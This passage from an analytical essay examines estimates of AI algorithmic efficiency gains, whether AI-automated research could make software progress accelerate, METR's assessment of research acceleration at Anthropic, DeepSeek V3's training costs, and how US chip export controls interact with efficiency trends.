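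The last row probably overstates the effect of AI labour, because the formula lets labour replace compute without limit. At a company with too few chips, many AI researchers would be waiting for experiments to finish. The AI Futures Model includes this limit for coding but not for research taste, since choosing better experiments gets more out of the same chips. The disagreement therefore depends on how much taste can improve and how much difference it makes.

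Both forecasts also leave out scale-dependent gains, which would shrink if training compute grew more slowly, however many experiments a company could run.

METR's recent results provide some evidence against strict proportionality. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons began to grow about twice as fast in 2024, although compute costs did not rise faster. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the formula of Whitfill and colleagues implies that efficiency improved almost 50-fold a year and that software accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

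That rate probably won't last. The slope in the formula comes from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which came out before most reasoning models. Since then, developers have moved compute into reinforcement learning, which at first produced large improvements with a small part of the training budget. They can't keep increasing that part at the same pace once it makes up much of the budget, and both the essay and Kokotajlo predict slower progress when this happens. Readers of the essay added that growth in the 80% time horizon seems to have returned to its earlier pace after OpenAI's o3 model.

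Past data from the companies cannot easily separate the effects of labour and experiment compute, because both grew at the same time. A better test would give research teams different amounts of each and compare the efficiency gains they find. A member of the AI Futures team suggested measuring the value of research taste by asking many researchers to work alone on speeding up the training of the same small model, then seeing how much their results differ.

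The AI Futures Project also cites preliminary evidence on AI's own research taste. In tests by P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. This would be stronger evidence if the model's choices also led to larger efficiency gains from a fixed number of experiments. If OpenAI's compute growth slows around 2028, its efficiency gains over the following year or two will provide a more direct test. Whitfill and colleagues' main model predicts that those gains would slow in the same proportion as compute growth, even if AI were doing most of the research by then.

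## Calculations of whether software progress alone could accelerate

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that software progress alone cannot accelerate. Other researchers use past data to estimate whether it could. They imagine a company that stops buying chips and hiring people and leaves the research to its AI systems. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which leads to better software. But the company makes the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger, and forecasters compare the two with a single ratio.

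### Returns to research and the dividing line at 1

In the equation behind both forecasts in the previous section, efficiency A settles at a steady growth rate of λ/β times the growth of research effort R. Here β measures how much harder improvements become to find, and λ falls below 1 when researchers working side by side duplicate each other's work. Efficiency has in fact grown at a roughly steady rate for years. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues use this to measure the returns to research without knowing λ or β:

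returns to research = λ/β = growth of A / growth of R

Both growth rates are logarithmic, so a gain of 3 times a year counts as ln 3, or about 1.10. If research effort also triples each year, the returns are 1.

Returns of r mean that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. If the returns are exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so the time per doubling stays the same. If the returns are 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research as the last, and about 30% less time. If they are 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, and twice as much time.

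*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, collects the main earlier estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made one in Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, and Davidson made another with Thomas Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision.

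| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

The choice of field more than doubles the central value. Language models are the most relevant field, but their efficiency is the hardest to measure, for the reasons given earlier.

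As Eth and Davidson pointed out, much of this work assumes a threefold yearly efficiency gain, which may be too low. The tenfold rate that Ho favours would roughly double the estimates. But he also suspects that progress sped up when companies turned to post-training. If so, forecasters should divide the tenfold rate only by the growth of research effort in the same recent years.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

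The ratio treats research effort as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into tasks and separates progress in capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks. This compute runs trained models, so he needs a rate of progress in inference efficiency.

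Acceleration requires fast enough progress in both. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant on some tasks while people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. The two conditions are

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input) > 1

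where σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another.

Tadepalli measures research input by the growth in staff at leading AI companies since late 2022, about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 on a natural-log scale. He uses an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on the same scale. The efficiency returns are then 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, barely above the dividing line of 1.

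Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the 3.2-fold yearly gain in inference efficiency on GPQA Diamond, which on its own would give returns of 1.36. The other half is split equally between three measures of training efficiency. The halving time of 8.4 months for language models gives returns of 1.15, and a nine-month halving time for image classifiers gives 1.07. The third measure, from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, counts only gains that did not depend on scale and gives 0.10. Tadepalli took it from an earlier version of their paper, but the current version gives nearly the same number. Without this measure, the average would be 1.26, so the result is close to 1 partly because he averaged three estimates above 1 with one far below it.

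METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He used the time people take on METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research hours that AI could not yet handle. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns come to 3.45.

That estimate depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of which took longer than 18.5 hours. When he included tasks of one to four hours, each doubling automated a much smaller share, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. Nobody has measured σ for AI research. If it were zero, meaning extra work on one task could never make up for missing work on another, the returns would also be about 1.4. Both changes together would reduce them to 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and much of the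 work in a research project has neither.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of his six inputs from ranges based on the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is a share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to span the literature, and he rightly warns against reading it as the probability of software-only acceleration. He says the data are too noisy and too historical to support a precise probability, even for someone who accepts the model completely. Different weights for the four efficiency sources would have produced a different share.

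Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs in the model, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### The ratio at other efficiency rates

The table repeats the efficiency calculation with other rates, keeping research input at 0.86. Its last column assumes that AI does all the research without duplicating work, and that progress starts at its current pace. Duplication would make the changes slower.

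| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Efficiency returns | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues | 0.86 | Halves in about 8 years |
| 2.5× | Tadepalli's average | 1.07 | Doubles in about 8 years |
| 3× | Usual rate for pre-training | 1.28 | Doubles in about 2 years |
| 10× | Ho's judgement, all of training | 2.68 | Doubles in about 4 months |

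The break-even rate of efficiency growth is 2.4 times a year, the growth rate of staff, but exceeding it slightly has almost no practical effect. Efficiency would have to rise about 40,000-fold before the pace of progress doubled if returns were 1.07, but only threefold if they were 2.68. Forecasters who check only whether returns exceed 1 would treat threefold and tenfold annual growth in efficiency alike, although the first implies a gradual change over years and the second a very short takeoff.

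Another problem is that the table's rates of 2.1, 3 and 10 measure training efficiency, while Tadepalli's model requires inference efficiency. A company that can train a model with a tenth of the compute can't necessarily run ten times as many copies on its chips. The newer of the two Qwen models from the first section cost much less to train but more to use.

Companies can convert savings between training and inference to some extent. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute can reduce the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. He also takes some comfort in the 3.2-fold yearly gain in inference efficiency being close to the usual rate for pre-training. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the inference figure comes from a small number of open models released between April 2024 and November 2025. Prices for a fixed capability have fallen much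 faster, by 9 to 900 times a year depending on the test, but those declines also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in how companies set prices.

### The 15% threshold of Cunningham and colleagues

Tadepalli's efficiency condition concerns how many AI researchers a company can run. In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues look instead at how much better AI models help with research. More efficient training produces a more capable model, the model increases research effort, and the extra effort makes training more efficient still. The loop sustains itself if

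returns to research × increase in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency > 1

One calculation sets the returns to research at ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, on the assumption that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all grow about threefold a year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the calculation assumes that an efficiency gain of the same size has the same effect. For software progress alone to accelerate, each additional point therefore has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

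Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time AI may not have helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point, so each improvement in AI would lead to a further improvement a little over half as large.

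Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made a separate estimate from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him. A twofold increase over the same 16 points would be only 4.4% per point.

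However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI models went from being little used to heavily used. If the whole fourfold increase had come with the last eight points, the average over those points would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect is probably growing and do not rule out acceleration in the near future.

The efficiency rate affects the threshold through the returns to research. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns rise to 2.1. On its own, this would lower the threshold from 15% to 7%, below the estimated 9%, and reverse the conclusion. But a higher efficiency rate also lowers the 6.5. The measured yearly rise in capability scores stays the same, so if software contributed more to it, each unit of effective compute must have contributed less. With training compute growing fivefold a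 year, moving from threefold to tenfold reduces the 6.5 to about 4.5. The threshold is then about 11%, still above 9%, though the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

Research inputs may also now be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this has made total research effort grow faster, the same efficiency progress implies lower returns to that effort, and the threshold rises.

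The calculation leaves out the effect Tadepalli describes, in which cheaper AI labour means more of it. Cunningham and colleagues add this effect in an appendix and find that it could be enough to make software progress accelerate. Yet an experiment by METR suggests that the effect is weak at present. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agents' results come from a single run, but they count against the assumption that research output will keep rising in proportion to the number of AI researchers.

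Partial success could also produce a short burst. If AI is good at writing faster code for chips but not at designing new architectures, progress will speed up until the code is about as fast as the hardware allows.

### If past gains came from larger training runs

All of these ratios assume that research effort produced the efficiency gains. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, argues that this assumption is wrong for a large part of the gains. If most of the gain up to 2023 came from scale-dependent changes, as Gundlach and colleagues found, measured efficiency would have kept rising with the size of training runs even without new research. The ratios wrongly include that rise in the returns to research.

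An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the available algorithms (A). Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. If AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips made A a thousand times larger, the company would gain nothing from any increase beyond T until it could do larger training runs.

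Gains measured at fixed compute are the right ones for this question, and they give lower returns. With Tadepalli's figure for research input, Forethought's 13-month doubling time at 10^18 FLOP gives returns of 0.74, and Patel and Han's combined rate of 1.57 times a year gives 0.52. Both rates are below the break-even rate of 2.4 times a year, but they exclude post-training, which may account for most of the recent progress.

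A shortage of compute for experiments is a different obstacle. Researchers need large test runs because many ideas that work in small ones fail in large ones. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Counting experiment compute as a research input lowers the ratio, because compute has grown faster than staff. In one version of Tadepalli's calculation, compute makes up two thirds of research spending, and total input grows by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. The ratio is then 0.80 with his own efficiency rate and 0.96 with the threefold rate.

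The returns needed for progress to accelerate also depend on labour's share of research effort, because AI systems can multiply research labour on fixed chips but cannot multiply the chips. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and AI doubles it, total effort rises by only 26%, and returns would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. The tenfold efficiency rate gives returns of only 2.0. With the two-thirds labour share that Whitfill and colleagues used, returns have to exceed 1.5, and the tenfold rate gives about 2.3. So even a forecaster who accepts Ho's rate needs to know how much of research depends on compute. Tadepalli leaves both training and experiment compute out of his model and describes it as a theory of what AI labour can contribute.

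One reply to the objection is that better data may account for much of recent progress, and its benefits may not depend on larger training runs. Ho suggests that AI researchers might accelerate progress simply by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI systems could help design such environments, even after the gains from filtering web text run out. That would help most in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and acceleration might be limited to those subjects.

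Another reply is that people have not yet found the right methods. An undiscovered algorithm might work extremely well at the scale companies can already afford, or many small improvements might add up. Ho thinks both are probably hard, since otherwise someone would have found them. But researchers have had little reason to look, because while training runs grew every year, the best strategy was to find methods that suited larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company with a fixed stock of chips would look for different methods, as university groups with small budgets already do. Past progress is therefore weaker evidence of what AI researchers could achieve under a compute limit.

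Forethought adds that acceleration might depend on when AI takes over the research. If each increase in training compute makes new algorithms worth using, then AI systems that take over research at 10^32 FLOP would find many algorithms that were useless at 10^27. These would also be easier to notice, since even a badly built version of a method with a thousandfold advantage will beat the old one. This would make acceleration more likely after a long build-up of compute than before it.

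Ho concludes that the objection makes a software intelligence explosion less likely than he used to think, but still possible. He gives about a 15% chance to an extreme case in which software improves by five orders of magnitude in one year. His caution seems justified, because the replies to the objection rely on what AI researchers might find, and the measurements at fixed compute all fall short. The most informative missing number is the yearly gain from post-training at constant compute.

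### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, was the first detailed outside study of acceleration inside a leading company. A small team spent 11 weeks on it. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

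METR's main estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment as finding a 1.9-fold increase on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica writes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4.

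METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff mostly use the models as assistants, and people still direct the research.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Staff put little effort into their answers, and a faster individual doesn't make a whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey by Anthropic, partly for its sample size and framing. The gap between 12 and 2 is also a good reason to doubt the fourfold figure behind the 9% estimate.

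If the overall pace of progress doubled and growth in compute contributed no more than before, software progress must have more than doubled. Suppose Anthropic's training compute has grown fivefold a year throughout and its efficiency used to improve threefold a year. Efficiency would now have to improve about 45-fold a year to account for all of the acceleration. If the pace rose only 1.4-fold, the lower estimate, efficiency would have to improve about ninefold a year. The 45-fold figure is so high that part of the measured acceleration may come from the benchmarks. METR cautions that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

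Even a true doubling would not prove that the returns to research exceed 1. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute was still growing. Using AI for research also adds a lot of labour, which temporarily speeds up progress whatever the returns are. If returns are below 1, progress would later slow again unless the company kept adding staff or chips. Evidence of returns above 1 would be a pace of progress that keeps rising by more than growth in labour and compute can explain.

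METR reports seeing no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is evidence against the compute-bottleneck objection, but METR has little confidence in the finding because its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. The finding also covers only a year, and Anthropic is not holding its compute fixed.

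Some readers drew stronger conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that full automation of AI research could be less than a year away if the trend continues. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR is more reserved in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold, and agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from them were low.

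Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret what they saw. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster.

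McCandlish says that Anthropic will publish an analysis within weeks. The analysis could narrow the uncertainty without revealing any methods if it included the growth rate of training efficiency and the split of research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Both are among the numbers that Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to release.

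## DeepSeek and the export controls on AI chips

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, which limits how much compute Chinese companies can use for training. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fast enough, the restriction may achieve little. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew public attention to this possibility when it reported training a GPT-4-level model for only $5.6 million and then charged very little for its next model. Technology shares plunged and a debate followed, according to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND.

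### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the total training time as 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. US rules allowed Nvidia to sell the H800 to China until October 2023. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU hours, or less than two months on 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 GPU hours, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour to get a training cost of $5.576 million.

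This figure covers only the final training of one model and, as DeepSeek notes, excludes earlier research and test runs. It also seems to exclude the training of one of DeepSeek's R1 models, which reason at length before answering. DeepSeek used distillation from that model to improve V3 in post-training.

V3 is usually compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU hours on H100 chips, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3. The number of training operations differs by about the same factor. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama.

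DeepSeek therefore got about as much work out of each chip-hour as Meta did, and almost all of the saving came from using fewer parameters per token. Its engineering still mattered, because this design is hard to run efficiently. If too many tokens go to the same specialised parts of the network, called experts, some chips fall behind while others wait. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowered an expert's selection score when the expert was overloaded and raised it when the expert was underused.

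DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which saves time and memory, and scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while computing. Slow data exchange is the main weakness of the H800, so the export controls probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on. Another method compresses the model's record of earlier tokens, which mainly saves memory when the model runs.

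Llama is a poor baseline for a trend because Meta had chosen a dense model when mixture-of-experts designs were already well known. Much of the 11-fold saving therefore reflects that choice rather than five months of progress, and compounding it to more than 300-fold a year would overstate the trend.

### Amodei's reply and the fourfold trend

Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* compares DeepSeek's V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which his company, Anthropic, had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less to train. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, so a training cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would have been normal. He concluded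 that V3 was on the trend at best.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate. If costs fell threefold a year, the expected saving would be a factor of about 5 to 6, which would put Sonnet's cost at roughly $25 million to $33 million. If they fell tenfold a year, the factor would be 11 to 20, which would put Sonnet's cost above $60 million. "A few tens of millions" fits the slower rates better, so V3 is not good evidence that efficiency improves tenfold a year. But outsiders can't check Sonnet's cost or the factor of two, and Amodei was defending both his company and a policy he had campaigned for.

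In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes doubts the fourfold annual rate, partly because of the double-counting already described. Over the seven years that Amodei had worked on language models, that rate would compound to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds too large to believe as a gain from algorithms. He also describes a company that buys chips able to process less precise numbers and then finds a way to train with such numbers. The company may count the saving as a software gain, although it should be credited to the better chips. DeepSeek's 8-bit training produced a saving of this kind.

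Amodei's wording supports the suspicion that his fourfold guess includes hardware gains. He introduces it by noting that an older estimate of 1.68 times a year left out hardware, and he later calls his figure a trend in cost. If it includes chip improvements of 1.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, software would account for about 2.7-fold a year, close to the usual threefold rate. Over seven years, software gains would then compound to about 1,000-fold, compared with 16,000-fold at four times a year.

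The mistake matters when a forecaster multiplies the fourfold rate by growth in training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute would seem to grow 20-fold instead of about 13-fold. The mistake matters less for Amodei's argument, in which he compares the dollar costs of two models.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Amodei considered R1 less important than V3. DeepSeek had made R1 by adding reinforcement learning to V3, much as OpenAI had done for its o1 model. This kind of training was so new that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million could bring huge gains, so several companies could catch up at once, regardless of how many chips they had. He expected this to end as spending on reinforcement learning rose into the hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

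### The argument that efficiency defeats the controls

The case against the controls can be set out in steps:

1. The controls work by limiting how much compute Chinese companies can use.
2. The compute needed for any given capability falls every year.
3. So a company with a fixed stock of chips will eventually reach any given capability.
4. The purpose of the controls is to keep such capabilities out of Chinese hands.
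5. So the controls will fail.

V3 is weak evidence about whether the controls limited DeepSeek's compute, because its cluster was about 4% of the chips the company reportedly had. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had, and that the chips had cost about $1 billion. Some of them were legal to sell, some had probably arrived before a ban, and some seemed to have been smuggled. Amodei argues that the controls could never have stopped a purchase of that size, but that $100 billion of chips would be much harder to hide.

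Every published estimate shows a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so a fixed stock of chips can do more each year for as long as the gains continue. The disagreement is mostly about the purpose of the controls. Amodei wants them to keep the United States ahead. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he thought a temporary lead could become lasting if AI then helped to build better AI. The controls can serve that purpose even if a rival cheaply reaches last year's level.

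The argument is much stronger if the controls are meant to prevent anyone in China from ever having a particular capability, such as help with designing biological weapons, because they can at most delay this.

### Who benefits more from efficiency

Amodei's reply assumes that companies spend their savings from efficiency gains on better models. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. It occurs alongside the access effect, which lets companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals, train models with a given capability. By the time they can, the largest investors have used the same gains to move further ahead.

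The balance between the two effects changes when a task has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute no longer gives the leader a useful advantage. The same could be true of a dangerous capability if a certain level is enough to cause harm. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to build defences before the capability spreads, for example by finding software vulnerabilities first. They are less hopeful about biology, where an attacker with a somewhat weaker model may still have the advantage.

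Their basic model also assumes that everyone benefits from the same methods, but leading companies have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek, however, published its methods, which also helped US companies. Amodei expected them to use any innovations that were new to them in training runs costing billions of dollars.

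Efficiency gains that grow with scale favour the developer with more compute. Suppose a new method gives a threefold gain at 10^24 FLOP and a sevenfold gain at 10^26. A developer with 10^26 FLOP starts with 100 times the compute of one with 10^24. Once both adopt the method, its advantage grows to 233 times, measured by the compute the old method would have needed. Research on mixture-of-experts models suggests that their efficiency advantage does grow with scale, so DeepSeek's approach would probably have saved even more compute in a larger run. A company without the chips for such a run can't get that extra gain or test which methods work at that scale.

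Distillation favours labs behind the frontier, which benefit from the teacher model's training compute without owning the chips. Restrictions on chip sales do not prevent it. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason why the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. If so, these savings depend on someone continuing to train better frontier models. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, so his comparison of costs would need revising if those reports were true.

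Followers can also skip training when a developer releases a model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with V3. Forecasters then don't need an efficiency estimate to predict how soon others will have the model's capabilities. Followers still need chips to run the model, and a country with few chips can run fewer copies, however efficient training becomes.

### The rules at the end of 2026

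The US has both tightened and loosened the controls since Amodei's essay. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A condition of the rule limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped for use in the United States.

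Few sales have followed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that orders were scarce. He attributed the scarcity to China's effort to build its own chips, where he thought it was probably many years behind.

Chinese companies also got compute by renting chips that data centres in Southeast Asia had bought. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. BIS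 now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited this all along.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses renting directly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts renting them out in this way. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US companies.

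The Korea Times also reports an exemption for systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is also a large online retailer, so the exemption's effect may depend heavily on how narrowly BIS interprets it.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule removed a restriction on exporting model weights, which had been part of a Biden-era rule that BIS never enforced.

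The licence limit is a fixed amount of hardware, so it becomes less restrictive as AI becomes more efficient. It is measured in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of these chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster 2.7 times as large, but 760 chips could have trained it in about five months.

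At DeepSeek's rate of work, those 760 chips could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, about a sixtieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. If catch-up efficiency improves threefold a year, a year-long run just below the limit could match Grok 4 after 3.7 years of progress. At tenfold it would take 1.8 years, and at Scher's 60-fold about one year. A company that also used its own chips could match Grok 4 sooner. BIS would need to lower the limit regularly to keep a given capability out of reach, but it would not need to do so just to keep Chinese companies behind the leaders, whose clusters are also growing.

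### What a catch-up rate shows about the controls

A catch-up rate converts a shortage of compute into a delay. Suppose two developers have equally good methods, but the leader has K times as much training compute. If compute grows by a factor g each year for both, and efficiency by a factor r, the follower's lag is

lag in years = ln K / (ln g + ln r)

If the follower's compute stops growing, it matches the leader's current model after a time of ln K / ln r. The table gives both results in months, assuming compute otherwise grows fivefold a year.

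| Leader's compute advantage | Both grow, efficiency 3× a year | Both grow, efficiency 10× a year | Follower frozen, efficiency 3× a year | Follower frozen, efficiency 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 10× | 10 | 7 | 25 | 12 |
| 30× | 15 | 10 | 37 | 18 |

Faster efficiency gains always shorten the delay that export controls cause, so the delay is shorter if the true rate is tenfold rather than threefold. Faster gains don't reduce the leader's advantage in compute, however. A government that wants two years to prepare for a dangerous capability should therefore care a great deal about the rate, while one that wants its own companies to have the best models should care more about the ratio of the leader's compute to its rivals'.

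The table also suggests that restricting the number of chips matters more than restricting their quality. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports President Trump's suggestion that Chinese companies might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when better ones exist. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of chip progress, a company using chips that old would get 2.3 to 3.4 times less compute for the same money. If it could buy as many as it could afford, using older chips would by itself put it only about four to five months behind at the threefold rate.

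The actual lag has been somewhat longer. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so this also roughly measures how far open-weight models lag. Amodei's estimate for V3 was similar, at 7 to 10 months.

In the formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute advantage of about 5-fold at the threefold efficiency rate and 10-fold at the tenfold rate. But the lag doesn't measure how much of that advantage the controls caused. Chinese companies may have had less money to spend, or chosen to wait for domestic chips. Distillation could also have hidden a larger shortage of compute. And because companies could rent restricted chips abroad for much of this period, a short lag is weak evidence that well-enforced controls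 would fail.

The November rule may provide a better test. If it stopped the growth of Chinese training compute while US training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the lag should grow by about seven months each year if efficiency improves threefold a year, or five months if it improves tenfold. If the lag stayed the same, Chinese companies would either still be getting more compute, from smuggled, rented or domestic chips, or be making up the difference through distillation or better methods. Estimates of the compute used in the largest Chinese training runs would help tell these explanations apart.

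## Training-compute thresholds in EU and US law

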